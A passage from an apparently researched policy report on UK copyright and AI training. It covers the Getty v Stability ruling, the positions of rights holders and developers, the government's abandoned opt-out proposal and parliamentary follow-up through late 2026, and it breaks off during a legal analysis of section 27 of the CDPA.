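Rights holders mainly want Parliament to create no new copyright exception. In its *written evidence (AIC0001)* to the Lords inquiry, the coalition called this the government's top priority and pointed to Australia, whose government had recently ruled out weakening copyright for AI. Meredith and Selhi also wanted the UK to follow Australia.

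Rights holders also want developers to have a legal duty to disclose their training data. The coalition wants this duty to cover how developers scrape copyright works and which ones they use. It doubts that a voluntary scheme would work, because developers have strong reasons not to join. Kiehl asked for more detailed disclosure, including when and in which country each copy was made.

Those details affect how well Getty's own case supports its argument for disclosure. Getty lacked evidence of where the training happened, and a list of works would not have provided it. A complete record of the kind Kiehl wants would have settled that question much sooner, but possibly in Stability's favour.

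Finally, the coalition wants the government to state that any company deploying a model in the UK must have trained it in accordance with UK copyright law, even if the training took place elsewhere. Meredith asked for a statement that developers who want to operate in the UK must negotiate with rights holders, and for legislation if they do not.

### Whether existing law is enough

Most of these organisations say that copyright law does not need to change. Doran, Ganley and Meredith called the UK system a "gold standard", and the coalition describes the law as "absolutely clear" that commercial developers need consent. In their view, rights holders lack a practical way to enforce it. Ganley put authors' median income from book sales at £7,000 and thought it unrealistic to expect them to pursue a company like Meta.

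The committee broadly agreed, concluding in March 2026 that the threat to creators came from widespread unlicensed use and limited transparency rather than from an outdated copyright framework, according to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026).

The Getty ruling does not weaken the rights holders' position on training in the UK, which the judge did not consider. Their position is much harder to defend for models trained abroad, because the judge held that the secondary infringement rules do not cover model weights that never contained a copy of a work, or models offered from foreign servers.

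Rights holders are therefore praising the existing law while asking for a rule that, according to the High Court, it does not contain. Mondaq's *House of Lords Committee endorses licensing first approach to AI and copyright* (2026) suggests that the most significant part of the committee's report may be its discussion of whether a licensing system can cover models trained abroad.

Getty argues that the judge misread the statute. When the High Court gave permission to appeal, it recognised that the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'*). If the Court of Appeal accepts Getty's reading, existing law could cover models that people download in the UK, but the secondary infringement rules would probably still not cover models hosted abroad.

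The government statement that the coalition wants would not be enough by itself, because the courts decide what the CDPA means. Legislation could close the gap, but rights holders are wary of reopening copyright law. The coalition warns that a change would bring years of further uncertainty, although it said this when arguing against a new exception. In a discussion of image rights, Selhi suggested legislating separately from the CDPA, as the UK did in 2006 when regulations gave artists a share of the price when their work is resold. Parliament could try something similar for imported models.

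### Differences among rights holders

Days before the ruling, Getty announced a multi-year agreement with Perplexity, an AI search company. According to Tobitt, the agreement lets Perplexity display Getty's pictures in its search tools, with a credit and a link to the source. Because a licence to display pictures does not permit training on them, the deal does not contradict Getty's position in court.

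Doran pointed out that Getty can afford to sue or negotiate, while individual photographers and their representative bodies were "not at those tables". Selhi called the agreement a content deal, in which an AI company pays for access to good pictures and their descriptions, rather than a copyright licence that benefits the people who own the rights. The distinction matters to the many photographers who own the copyright in pictures that Getty licenses, though neither witness gave figures for what those photographers receive.

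News publishers are similarly divided, since some of Meredith's members can negotiate with the largest AI companies but many local publishers cannot. Ganley said book publishing deals such as HarperCollins's need each author's consent and pay the author a single fee for permanent use because a model cannot unlearn a book.

Collective licensing could help those without bargaining power. The Copyright Licensing Agency, which already sells licences for copying books and magazines, told the committee that it planned to launch a voluntary, text-only licence for AI training in 2026. Selhi said the bodies representing visual artists had not joined because they could not tell whether a developer had taken a picture from a book cover, a magazine or a photograph of a gallery wall.

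Creators also differ over whether to license at all. When DACS surveyed 1,000 artists, 84% said they would license their works for AI training if paid; the rest were unwilling or unsure. In a survey by Doran's association, over 97% of photographers wanted compensation for past use, which Doran said had to come before any future licensing. A compulsory scheme that paid every creator whose work a developer used might satisfy those who mainly want income, but not those who want to be able to refuse. Requiring permission suits both groups, which helps explain why organisations with such different members can campaign for it together.

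Rights holders are less united on other reforms. Doran wants a new "personality right" to stop people using AI to imitate a photographer's style, which goes well beyond enforcing the present law. The coalition and DACS would let developers disclose their training data privately to the rights holders concerned. Newton-Rex wants public disclosure, because most individual creators otherwise could not check whether a developer had used their work.

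## The AI developers' case: learning from works should not need a licence

### Reactions to the ruling

Stability AI said it was pleased with the ruling and pointed out that Getty had voluntarily dropped most of its copyright claims (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Its general counsel, Christian Dowell, said the ruling "ultimately resolves the copyright concerns that were the core issue" (Jamaica Gleaner, 2025). Getty has since appealed. The law firm Sidley, in *The UK’s First Copyright vs. AI Decision* (2025), called the judgment a clear win for the AI industry, even though it left the legality of training in the UK undecided.

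Few others in the industry seem to have commented at the time. The three main trade bodies, techUK, the Startup Coalition and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), do not appear to have issued statements that day. They had already set out their views on training in the 2024 consultation or elsewhere, and all gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee five weeks after the ruling.

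Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition, which represents early-stage British technology companies, told the committee that Getty's case had failed partly because Stability had shown that it did all its training lawfully in the United States. The judge made no finding on where the training took place or whether it was lawful, and Ali acknowledged that US litigation was continuing. Ali's main point was that a British company had trained its model abroad, and that the UK had to decide whether to be "makers or takers" of AI.

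### Learning and copying

Developers argue that training teaches a model facts and patterns, which copyright does not protect. They also argue that the web holds too many works to license one by one. Since other countries allow training without a licence, they say, a strict UK rule would only move training abroad and bring creators nothing.

According to the UK government, Google's response to the consultation said that generative models are "not databases or information retrieval systems" but networks storing "learned relationships" between tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Roxanne Carter, who leads on AI and copyright policy at Google, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in January 2026 that a model trained only on the phrase "peanut butter" would learn that "butter" follows "peanut", but not that "allergy" can too. More varied data teaches the model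 more of these relationships and makes it less likely to repeat any one source.

The High Court's finding about Stable Diffusion fits this description, although Getty had not tried to prove otherwise. Carter called memorisation a rare early problem and did not think the risk remained, but a Munich court has found that an OpenAI model memorised song lyrics.

In their legal argument, AI developers compare models with people. Matthew Sinclair of the CCIA, whose members include many of the largest AI developers, told the committee that copyright was never meant to police learning. He said he reads copyright material all day and charges for work that draws on it, without infringing anyone's rights. In a June 2026 white paper, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, likened training to an art student taking inspiration from a gallery, according to Complete Music Update's *Google says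 AI training is definitely fair use* (2026). The comparison covers style as well as facts, since the student may adopt another painter's general manner of working.

On this view, copyright should apply to what a model produces. If a generated picture copies an existing one, the owner can sue, just as they could if someone had made the copy with ordinary editing software. Sinclair did not think it mattered whether the developer makes money, because people also sell work that draws on what they have read.

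However, a computer has to copy a work to learn from it. When Viscount Colville, a member of the committee, raised this, Sinclair agreed that developers make copies but called the copying "non-expressive", meaning the developer does not generally share the copies with anyone. Sinclair said this was why a text-and-data-mining exception was needed.

Section 17 of the CDPA covers electronic storage even if nobody looks at the copy. The comparison with learning is therefore stronger as a reason for Parliament to create an exception than as a defence under current law. Japan already has a similar exception. It covers uses that are not meant to let anyone enjoy the ideas or feelings expressed in a work, provided that they do not unreasonably harm the rights holder. Official Japanese guidance indicates that the exception does not extend to generating material similar to protected works.

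Lord Knight raised the rights holders' objection that somebody usually pays for what people read or watch. Sinclair replied that an exception would cover only works the developer had lawful access to, and did not expect anyone on the panel to defend the use of pirated copies. This answers the objection for a book the developer has bought. It is a weaker answer for a photographer who displays pictures online to attract commissions and then has to compete with the model. Colville also pointed out that a trained model is a product its owner can sell. This weakens the comparison with a person, because nobody can package a person's education and sell it to millions of customers.

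### Why developers say they cannot license the web

According to Sinclair, developers train some models on billions or even trillions of web pages, and the value of any one item is "in effect, zero". If so, finding and negotiating with its owner would cost far more than the item is worth to the developer.

Developers may also not know whom to ask for a licence, or whether they need one. The UK has no central register of copyright works. Carter told the committee that content on the internet carries no copyright label, so a developer can't easily tell a protected photograph from one that is out of copyright or has no traceable owner. A single pop song may involve separate rights in the tune, words, recording and performances.

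Some data is useful for training AI but has no other market. Antony Walker, deputy chief executive of techUK, which represents almost 1,200 technology companies, gave the example of blurry photographs, which can help to train a driverless car's software to interpret its surroundings.

Even ordinary licensing can be slow. Guy Gadney runs Charismatic.ai, a British company that has developed storytelling software with Channel 4 and Aardman Animations. He told the committee that licensing John Wyndham's novel *The Kraken Wakes* for a video game took more than a year.

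Developers pay for some material. Google is willing to buy access to archives, specialised datasets and works whose owners have opted out of training, and Carter said it had made deals with Bloomsbury and Imperial to include British content in its training data. But Google does not believe it should pay to train on content that is not behind a paywall, as Tobitt reported in *Google IP boss* (2026). Carter expected a new exception to lead to more deals, because it would make clear what developers were paying for. The committee's chair, Baroness Keeley, was sceptical. Earlier witnesses had warned that if Google would not pay for training data, nobody else would. Google was the only large developer at the session, and Keeley said other platforms had felt unable to attend.

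In reply to the argument about scale, Colville, who works in television, pointed out that broadcasters have to clear the rights in everything they show, however complicated that is. Sinclair answered that this would be impossible with billions of sources. But even if permission is hard to get, it doesn't follow that the use should be free. In December 2025 an Indian government department proposed letting developers train on any work they could lawfully access, in return for royalties that a public agency would collect for rights holders. In the UK consultation, a research centre at Bournemouth University pointed to a broad exception combined with a levy on AI systems. Under either scheme, developers would avoid the negotiations but still have to pay.

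### Training in other countries

In March 2026 techUK responded to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026), which had advised against a new copyright exception with an opt-out. According to techUK (2026), the United States, Japan, Singapore and the European Union all offer developers clearer rules than the UK. Singapore's exception is especially broad because it covers commercial training and can protect a developer who unknowingly uses an infringing copy.

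Walker complained that the committee had not wanted to hear about other countries. The transcript partly supports this, since Keeley repeatedly brought the trade bodies back to UK law. But the witnesses also overstated their case. Sinclair said every major economy had arrived at the outcome developers want. The EU lets rights holders opt out of commercial mining, American courts are still deciding how far fair use extends, Australia has ruled out an exception, and India may require payment.

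The developers' economic argument is that strict UK rules cannot keep British works out of AI models. The Startup Coalition told the government that developers would train on UK data whether or not rights holders opted out, and the only difference would be that the UK "will not see the economic upside". techUK warned that the UK could become mainly a market for models built abroad. Less training at home would reduce demand for British data centres and computing power.

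Google's UK head of public policy, Katie O'Donovan, made the same argument to the *Daily Telegraph* in June 2026. O'Donovan said that companies building data centres or AI businesses in the UK have to go to another jurisdiction to train a model, and that this "puts a ceiling on the sophistication" of the country's AI economy.

It is hard to know how much copyright affects these decisions. Google had recently announced a £5 billion investment in the UK under the existing law, including £1 billion for a data centre, although Carter called the copyright framework a top consideration. Walker ranked copyright about equally with computing power, energy prices, capital and skills. A UK exception might not bring developers back if they can always train abroad. The UK government noted that firms already based elsewhere may see little reason to move their training.

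Another reply, from Complete Music Update, is that the threat to leave loses its force if rights holders also win in the United States and elsewhere, which it admitted was a "very big 'if'". The claim that strict rules bring creators nothing is also too broad, because some developers cannot easily move their work abroad and would need licences to do it in the UK.

### The split over an opt-out

Developers generally want an exception for commercial training, but they disagree about whether rights holders should be able to opt out. In the 2024 consultation, 3% of respondents supported Option 3, an exception that would have let rights holders opt out. Option 2, a broad exception with no opt-out, had the least support, although its backers included some of the largest AI developers.

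Google supported a modified version of option 3 and a separate exception for research. It said rights holders should have "choice and control", and pointed to robots.txt, a file in which website owners state which pages automated crawlers may collect. In 2023 it introduced Google-Extended, a setting that lets publishers refuse AI training and still appear in Google's search results.

Some members of techUK considered option 3 the "minimum bar necessary" for the UK to remain competitive. The software company Adobe said that developers would find option 2 more attractive, but that the government also had to address creators' concerns. Walker was still defending option 3 in December 2025, when Keeley reminded the witnesses that the government no longer favoured it. Walker thought the exception would encourage developers to train in the UK, and the opt-out would then lead them to negotiate for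 the works that owners had withheld.

OpenAI, Anthropic and the Startup Coalition preferred option 2. OpenAI said AI businesses need legal certainty before they invest billions of pounds. Anthropic thought a broad exception would improve safety, reduce bias and strengthen competition. The Startup Coalition argued that the other options would entrench the largest technology companies' advantages over start-ups.

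Several companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models that others adapt, feared that an opt-out would leave the exception with little effect. These models need billions of works. If many owners opted out, a developer in the UK would again need licences, especially for the most valuable material, and could avoid this by training in a country with no opt-out. Citing the Reuters Institute, Sinclair told the committee that 48% of news publishers were already blocking OpenAI's crawler in 2023. Sinclair offered the figure as evidence that opt-outs are practical, but blocking on that scale is also what worries some developers.

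OpenAI was also concerned about when owners could opt out. If they could do so at any point, OpenAI would have to check its data before every training run, remove the newly reserved works and retrain. Many developers would therefore prefer an opt-out to count only if it is in place when they collect the data. That would be simpler for them, but a photographer who learned about the dataset a year later would have no remedy under the opt-out.

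Many creators instead expect few people to opt out, because doing so is difficult and their works appear on many websites they do not control. The government said it could not reliably forecast how many works would remain available. Developers' choice between options 2 and 3 depends partly on how many works they expect to remain available, and partly on whether they think Parliament would ever pass an exception without an opt-out.

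### Why the ruling does less for British start-ups

The law firm Travers Smith considers the judgment significant because it clarifies how UK copyright law applies to models trained overseas and then offered in the UK. Unless the Court of Appeal disagrees, the ruling protects the developers of these models from liability for secondary infringement if the models have never contained a copy of a protected work.

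Most British start-ups are in a different position. The Startup Coalition told the government that many work at the "application layer", fine-tuning an existing model for a particular task. Suppose a company in London adapts an American model for legal research. After the ruling, it can download the model with more confidence. But if it copies legal textbooks onto a UK computer to fine-tune the model, section 17 applies, and the company needs a licence unless an exception covers the copying.

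The company could try to do this work abroad, but the UK government notes that small firms have fewer resources to research another country's law. The ruling therefore gives large developers a clearer reason to train overseas but leaves many start-ups under UK rules they find restrictive.

Ali was also concerned that a start-up that builds on an American model might be held liable for copyright works inside it, even though it can't find out what the original developer used. The High Court's ruling reduces this risk but does not remove it, because secondary infringement is still possible if a model does contain a copy.

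A broad exception would not solve all of these firms' problems either. Specialist data is often not on the open web, and the exceptions in the consultation required lawful access. The legal research company would still have to pay a publisher for access to paywalled textbooks, although it might not need separate permission to analyse them.

Small AI companies do not all agree with the trade bodies. Gadney told the committee that anyone who uses someone else's copyright material commercially has a moral reason to pay, although the legal position was less clear. Gadney wanted the government to support a British language model whose developers had paid for their training data, but warned against laws that would disadvantage British AI companies, which often receive new models two or three weeks after their foreign competitors.

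### An exception for science and research

Many researchers and libraries want a narrower exception than the large developers do. The current text-and-data-mining exception covers only non-commercial research, which causes problems when universities work with companies or researchers want to turn their findings into a product. The Libraries and Archives Copyright Alliance asked the government to broaden it to cover more kinds of research, including partnerships between public bodies and businesses. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, suggested allowing research and development before a product reaches the market, and requiring licences and transparency when it does. The BioIndustry Association, whose members use AI to study diseases and develop treatments, argued that anyone who has lawfully acquired information should have the same right to analyse it by machine as to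 read it.

The legal academics Emily Hudson and James Parish proposed reforms to support "the genuine advancement of human knowledge" rather than "look-alike essays … and images". Their approach keeps the most persuasive part of the argument from learning, which is that analysis can extract facts without taking an author's expression. It also avoids much of the objection about competition, because a tool that searches for promising drugs does not compete with the papers it analyses. But it would not satisfy companies such as OpenAI, because a general-purpose model can write look-alike essays as well as help scientists.

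Such an exception could still cost some rights holders money, particularly academic publishers, whose customers are often researchers. RELX, which publishes journals and sells analytical tools, wanted guidance stating that anyone who trains a model under the existing research exception must obtain licences before commercialising it. Baroness Keeley urged the government to rule out a new commercial research exception, arguing that it would remove incentives to license, according to WiredGov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report*.

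## The government's position: from an opt-out to no preferred option

Since 2022, two UK governments have proposed a copyright exception for commercial AI training, and both have backed away from it. Ministers confirmed in March 2026 that they no longer had a preferred option and would gather more evidence before changing the law.

### The 2022 proposal and the 2024 consultation

The Conservative government proposed a broad exception for text and data mining in 2022. In January 2024 it confirmed to a House of Commons committee that it was not going ahead. According to SCL's *UK government response to CMS AI and creative technology report published* (2024), the government planned to publish a code of practice on copyright and AI in early 2024. The question was still open when Labour took office in July 2024.

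The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee noted that Labour wanted to make Britain both a "global creative superpower" and "an AI maker, not an AI taker". Option 3, a copyright exception with an opt-out, was meant to serve both aims. When the government opened the 2024 consultation, it said that "the status quo cannot continue" and presented option 3 as its preferred solution.

### What Parliament required ministers to do

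The consultation overlapped with the passage of the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Ministers resisted amendments from Baroness Kidron that would have made developers disclose the works they trained on, but accepted three reporting duties as a compromise. These became sections 135 to 137 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

Section 135 required the government to assess the economic impact of all four options in the consultation, and section 137 required it to publish a progress statement in December 2025.

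Section 136, headed *Report on the use of copyright works in the development of AI systems*, set out the largest task. Within nine months of the Act's passing, the Secretary of State had to report on the four options and any suitable alternatives. The report also had to make proposals on five subjects:

- technical measures for controlling how developers access and use works
- the effect of copyright on developers' access to data
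- disclosure by developers of the works they use and how they obtain them
- licensing
- enforcement, including enforcement by a regulator

On each subject, the Secretary of State had to cover AI systems developed outside the UK and consider the likely effect on individuals and small businesses.

These duties gave ministers a deadline of 18 March 2026 but did not require them to change the law or even to choose one of the four options.

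### The retreat before and after the ruling

Ministers had started to retreat from option 3 before the High Court ruled in the Getty case on 4 November 2025, so the ruling cannot explain why the government changed its mind. The Lords committee traced the new position to 10 September, when the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, gave evidence to a Commons committee. On 16 October, she told MPs that "if it does not work for creatives, it will not work for us", according to Westminster Brief's *Creative copyright*.

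The judgment did not make the government's choice any easier, because the judge had not decided whether training in the UK needs a licence. Ministers kept to the timetable in the Act. On 7 January 2026, the minister Ian Murray answered an MP's question about regulating the commercial use of copyright material by generative AI, saying the priority was to "get this right - not legislate prematurely", according to Parallel Parliament's *Copyright* (2026).

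The progress statement of 15 December 2025 mostly described meetings. An excerpt published by Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that tracks parliamentary business, lists roundtables with the media, creative industries, AI developers and academics, and separate discussions with MPs and peers. The government had also set up four technical working groups, on control and technical standards, information and transparency, licensing, and wider support for creators.

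Nandy and the science and technology secretary, Liz Kendall, explained the change of course to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 13 January 2026. Kendall called it a "genuine reset moment". Nandy said it had been "a mistake to start with a preferred model", because the consultation had shown that the effects of each option would vary between creative industries. The government had also met unexpected problems with the opt-out that it did not yet know how to solve.

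Baroness Keeley asked whether the UK would follow Australia and rule out a broad new exception, but neither minister would commit to that. They were firmer on disclosure. When asked whether a workable transparency scheme would be mandatory, Nandy said the government had already promised to legislate and that she had not yet heard a reason not to.

### What the consultation responses show

The government received 11,520 responses to the 2024 consultation, 10,110 through an online form and 1,410 by email. According to the UK government, 81% supported option 1 (licensing in all cases), 10% supported option 0 (no change) and 3% supported option 3, its own proposal. So 91% chose an option that would create no new exception.

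The December progress statement had reported that 88% of online responses backed option 1, 3% backed option 3 and 0.5% backed option 2, a broad exception without an opt-out. The March 2026 figures also include emails. If the two sets are otherwise comparable, only about three in ten emails backed option 1, possibly because people writing emails did not have to name any of the four options.

Neither set of figures measures public opinion, because people chose whether to respond and most responses reflected the views of rights holders and the creative industries. The government said that many responses repeated or built on template letters and survey answers distributed by campaigners. A campaign can produce thousands of similar responses, while a trade body may send one on behalf of hundreds of companies.

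The creative industries employed 2.4 million people in 2023, compared with around 86,000 in the AI sector in 2024. Even if people in both had been equally likely to respond to the consultation, creators would have far outnumbered developers. People who use AI at work, for instance in hospitals or engineering firms, also have an interest in the outcome, but the government warned that responses from AI users might not reflect the full range of sectors.

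People who send a template response presumably still agree with it, and officials read every response individually. The results are good evidence that opposition to an exception was widespread and organised among creators. They are much weaker evidence of whether option 1 would work, or of how many people outside the creative industries would support it.

Option 3 was designed as a compromise but satisfied few people on either side. Its lack of support among the companies it was supposed to attract may have damaged it more than the percentages did. Kendall told the Lords committee that many AI companies, large and small, had also opposed it, for different reasons. Some developers and researchers thought it would be more restrictive than other countries' rules and so would not make the UK competitive.

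### The Lords committee's advice

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its report on 6 March 2026, twelve days before the government's deadline. The committee had held seven evidence sessions, heard 21 witnesses and received 29 written submissions. It had also examined AI and copyright in several earlier inquiries.

The committee found only limited evidence that weaker copyright law would significantly expand the UK's AI sector. It considered the harm to rights holders "predictable", because a broad commercial exception would remove developers' incentive to buy licences. It therefore called an exception "a poor bet" that would trade an established strength for speculative gains.

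This is a reasonable way to weigh a likely cost against an uncertain benefit, but the size of the cost is uncertain too. The government later pointed out that most training is likely to happen in the countries with the most permissive rules. If so, a UK exception might make little difference to the licences the largest developers buy.

The committee wanted ministers to say immediately that they would not introduce an exception with an opt-out, and to publish a final decision on AI and copyright within a year. It also recommended:

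- a legal duty on developers to disclose their training data, designed to avoid disproportionate burdens on small British firms
- protection against unauthorised digital replicas, which imitate a person's face or voice, and against harmful imitations of a creator's style
- support for a licensing market that works for developers and rights holders of different sizes, and ways to ensure that payments reach individual creators
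- common technical standards for reserving rights, recording where data came from and labelling AI-generated content, with legislation if necessary
- "sovereign" AI models, developed under domestic control, that are more open about their training data and respect copyright

The committee also criticised ministers for mixed messages and a long consultation, which it said had undermined trust and stalled licensing and investment.

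### The March 2026 decision

The government published its report and the economic impact assessment on 18 March 2026. It wrote that a broad exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". In a statement the UK Parliament published the same day, ministers went slightly further, saying that the government no longer had a preferred option. They acknowledged that the creative industries had overwhelmingly rejected the opt-out.

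The UK government gave three reasons for dropping its preference: the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in the AI sector and in other countries' laws. The government did not know whether copyright reform would attract significant AI investment, or how much the country would gain if it did. It was also unsure how copyright affects the use of AI, as distinct from its development, particularly as AI agents become more common.

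Since the consultation closed, more copyright cases had also reached the courts abroad, especially in the United States. New transparency rules had come into effect in parts of the US and in the European Union, where they were already under review. Developers and rights holders had signed more licensing deals, but the effects were hard to judge because many of the terms were private.

The government did not adopt another of the four options. Its main proposals were to:

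- gather more evidence and consider alternative approaches
- work with industry and experts on best practice for input transparency, which would "inform any future potential legislation"
- stay out of the licensing market "at this stage"
- support technical tools that the market develops, and keep the need for regulation under review
- look for barriers to enforcement and consider how to reduce them
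- continue monitoring developments and court decisions abroad that affect models trained outside the UK

Most of these are proposals to monitor, consult or do more research. That appears to satisfy section 136, which required proposals on each subject but did not require them to change the law.

The government had become more cautious about transparency. In January Nandy had spoken of a commitment to legislate, but two months later the government described legislation only as a possibility. It agreed that disclosure can help rights holders assert their rights, but it also wanted to avoid disproportionate effects on AI development and use. Most technology companies had asked for high-level, industry-led commitments.

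The decision not to intervene in licensing was closer to what rights holders wanted. Many respondents had opposed legislation on the terms of deals, and creative organisations thought transparency would do more to help the market grow. Nandy had told the Lords committee of a strong view in the working groups that the government should create the right conditions and leave the parties to negotiate. She was less confident that this would help individuals and small businesses, because many existing deals had worked best for large companies.

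But the government is testing its own marketplace, the Creative Content Exchange. Museums, archives, broadcasters and other public bodies hold material that AI developers might pay for, but much of it is not available to developers or has not been digitised. UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder, is paying for a 12-month pilot, which officials planned to start in January 2026 and review halfway through. Nandy hoped the exchange would help establish a fair price for creative data and eventually give smaller rights holders an alternative to going to court. The exchange could not by itself make developers pay for works that are already free to download.

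The government's clearest proposal for changing copyright law concerned computer-generated works rather than AI training. Under a rule dating from 1988, the CDPA protects some works that a computer generates without a human author. The government found no evidence that the rule was still valuable and proposed to remove it, while keeping copyright for works that people make with AI assistance.

### Whether waiting helps

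The best argument for keeping the present law for now is that a new exception would be hard to reverse. If Parliament allowed developers to train on works without permission and later repealed the exception, it could stop further copying but could not easily remove those works from models already trained.

Waiting could also give Parliament better information. If American courts find that developers need licences, the UK will have less reason to create an exception to compete with the United States. The EU rule that option 3 resembled may also change. Slaughter and May's *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI* noted in May 2026 that the European Commission had begun reviewing the directive that contains the rule. If the UK had copied the rule in 2025, it might have had to revise its law almost immediately.

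Nandy added that the technology keeps changing the problem. News publishers had initially worried that opting out of AI training would also remove them from Google's search results. By January 2026, they were more worried about people reading AI-written summaries instead of the original articles, a problem that a law written around the earlier concern might have done little to address.

However, the delay favours developers that have already trained models on unlicensed works abroad, because they can keep selling those models while the government gathers evidence. Photographers and authors who want to be paid for that use gain nothing from waiting. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned that the UK was drifting towards "tacit acceptance of large-scale, unlicensed use", with most of the benefits going to a few American companies.

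Ministers accepted some of this criticism. Nandy told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in January that the lack of clarity had already had "a really detrimental effect on both industries". Both creators and technology companies in the working groups had put clarity and certainty first. Lord Knight said the government's earlier suggestions that the law was uncertain had discouraged licensing. British start-ups that want to train or fine-tune models in the UK also lose out if they cannot tell which rules will apply in two years' time.

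In its May 2026 response to the Lords committee, the government stated the present law more plainly, writing that developers must obtain licences to use copyright works "unless they can show an existing copyright exception applies". Rights holders can rely on this clearer statement in negotiations, but it does not establish whether a particular developer copied their work in the UK.

The argument for waiting is therefore strong for a new exception but weaker for a disclosure duty. Parliament could tighten or repeal such a duty later, and Nandy had already said the government was committed to one. The working groups had found gaps in the technical tools, and a badly drafted duty could burden small firms without helping creators. These problems justify taking time to consult on a draft, but they do not explain why the government stopped promising legislation.

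The delay also has no fixed end. For now the law is unchanged, which amounts to option 0. Only 10% of respondents chose that option, and the government had said in 2024 that the status quo could not continue.

### Promised work and a change of administration

The government replied to the Lords committee on 15 May 2026 in its *Government response to the Committee's report 'AI, copyright and the creative industries'*, which largely repeated the March position. Slaughter and May observed that the government still had not expressly ruled out a broader exception for text and data mining. The government also promised four pieces of work: a consultation on digital replicas, a taskforce on labelling, a review of creators' control over their works online, and a working group to help smaller creative organisations license their content.

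Keeley welcomed the confirmation that the opt-out was no longer preferred, but said that best practice alone would not promote licensing or make developers comply, according to WiredGov. She wanted a legal duty of transparency for large developers. She also suggested that the government could, without needing new copyright law, insist on transparency and respect for copyright from the companies it supports through its new Sovereign AI Fund.

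Two months later, Andy Burnham's new administration reorganised the departments responsible for this work. Until then, the culture department and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had jointly led on AI and copyright. Saran (2026) reported in July, in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, that the government had disbanded the science and technology department. Kanishka Narayan became minister for AI, attending Cabinet and working across the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The trade publication World IP Review headlined its report *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK's first Cabinet-level AI Minister*.

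In August, Keeley appealed directly to Burnham in a *Rolling Stone UK* article, *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI* (2026).

Ten days later, the new business department set out the government's position in reply to a petition. Edward Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, which had collected more than 10,000 signatures, called for a legal duty on AI developers to disclose the copyright works they train on. The department said it was considering what information would be useful to creators and what developers could reasonably provide. This work would show whether there was "an appropriate role for government", and the department was considering the petition's proposal among others. It did not promise a bill or give a date for a decision.

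Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, has also pressed for answers. She told the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society in an interview, *If authors can't make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026), that her committee's role was to "hold the Government's feet to the fire". In a letter of 13 October 2026 to Ian Murray, by then minister for creative industries, media and online safety, she said it was still unclear which minister and department had lead responsibility for AI and copyright (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

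Dinenage asked what the culture department was doing to make sure the government's AI strategy reflected creators' interests, and how the government was supporting collective licensing. She also asked about the work promised in May, some of which was already late.

| Promised work | Timing given in May 2026 | Position by mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation on digital replicas | Launch in summer 2026 | Dinenage was still asking for a launch date |
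| Taskforce on labelling AI-generated content | Interim report in autumn 2026 | Dinenage asked whether the taskforce had made progress and the autumn date still held |
| Review of creators' control over their works online, including input transparency | No publication date | In progress in August, but not yet published |
| Working group for smaller and independent creative organisations | Launch in the coming months | The government said in August that it was setting the group up |

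The review of creators' control matters most to the dispute over AI training, because the government has said it will use the review to decide whether to consider a legal duty of disclosure. Dinenage asked Murray to reply by 30 October. No published reply had been found by early December 2026, although he may have answered privately.

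## Whether UK copyright should reach models trained abroad

While ministers gathered evidence, Getty took the question of imported models to the Court of Appeal. Most generative AI models on the UK market were trained abroad, as Slaughter and May pointed out, so the answer matters for many models besides Stable Diffusion. The court can only interpret the CDPA as it stands, so it is for Parliament to decide whether the law should cover these models.

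### Two readings of section 27

Under section 27(3), an imported article is an infringing copy if "its making in the United Kingdom would have constituted an infringement of the copyright" in a work. A court must therefore imagine that the maker did the same thing in the UK. It does not matter whether the making was lawful where it happened.

Section 27(3) also covers an article if making it in the UK would have breached an exclusive licence. Suppose a record label gives one company the exclusive right to press an album in the UK and lets another company press it in Brazil. The discs pressed in Brazil are lawful there, but they can be infringing copies if a trader brings them to the UK.

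Getty reads section 27 as a complete definition, under which an article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, even if the article never contained a copy. The High Court added the condition that the article must have contained a copy at some time.

Both sides can rely on a provision in the CDPA about how to read "infringing copy". Section 27(1) tells courts to construe the term in accordance with section 27, which helps Getty because that section nowhere requires the article to contain a copy. But section 17(1) defines "copying and copies" throughout the same Part of the Act as reproducing a work. The judge thought "copy" had to keep this meaning within "infringing copy". Getty argues that she was wrong to apply section 17 to a term that Parliament had already defined in section 27.

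Section 27(6) also suggests that Parliament thought of infringing copies as copies. It extends "infringing copy" to include "a copy" that certain other sections treat as infringing. For example, someone may buy software on terms that let them make a backup, then sell the software and keep the backup. Under section 56, the backup becomes an infringing copy after the sale. The wording of section 27(6) is weak evidence, however, because a provision that adds some copies to a definition need not limit what the definition already covers.

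The table applies both readings to five things that somebody might bring into the UK.

| Imported item | Getty's reading | The High Court's reading |
|---|---|---|
| A CD pressed abroad without the rights holder's permission | Infringing copy | Infringing copy |
| A hard drive holding unlicensed training pictures | Infringing copy | Infringing copy |
| Weights that have contained a copy of a photograph | Infringing copy | Infringing copy |
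| Weights trained on a photograph that never contained a copy of it | Infringing copy | Not an infringing copy |
| A CD of new songs whose producer made unlicensed copies of old records while writing them | Depends on how much of the process counts as "making" | Not an infringing copy, unless the songs reproduce part of the old records |

An ordinary pirated CD fits both readings, because pressing the disc copies the recording and also produces an object that contains it. Training a model, however, can involve copying works without producing weights that contain them. Stability's training computers stored the photographs and loaded them into the memory of graphics processors. Under the reasoning in *Sony v Ball*, memory chips like these would be infringing copies while they held the pictures, if someone did the same in the UK. But nobody shipped the chips to the UK, and users there downloaded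 only the weights, which are a separate file.

Getty answers that the copying and the making of the model happened together, because exposure to the copies changes the weights. This connection is much closer than the one between a novel and the pirated books its author once read.

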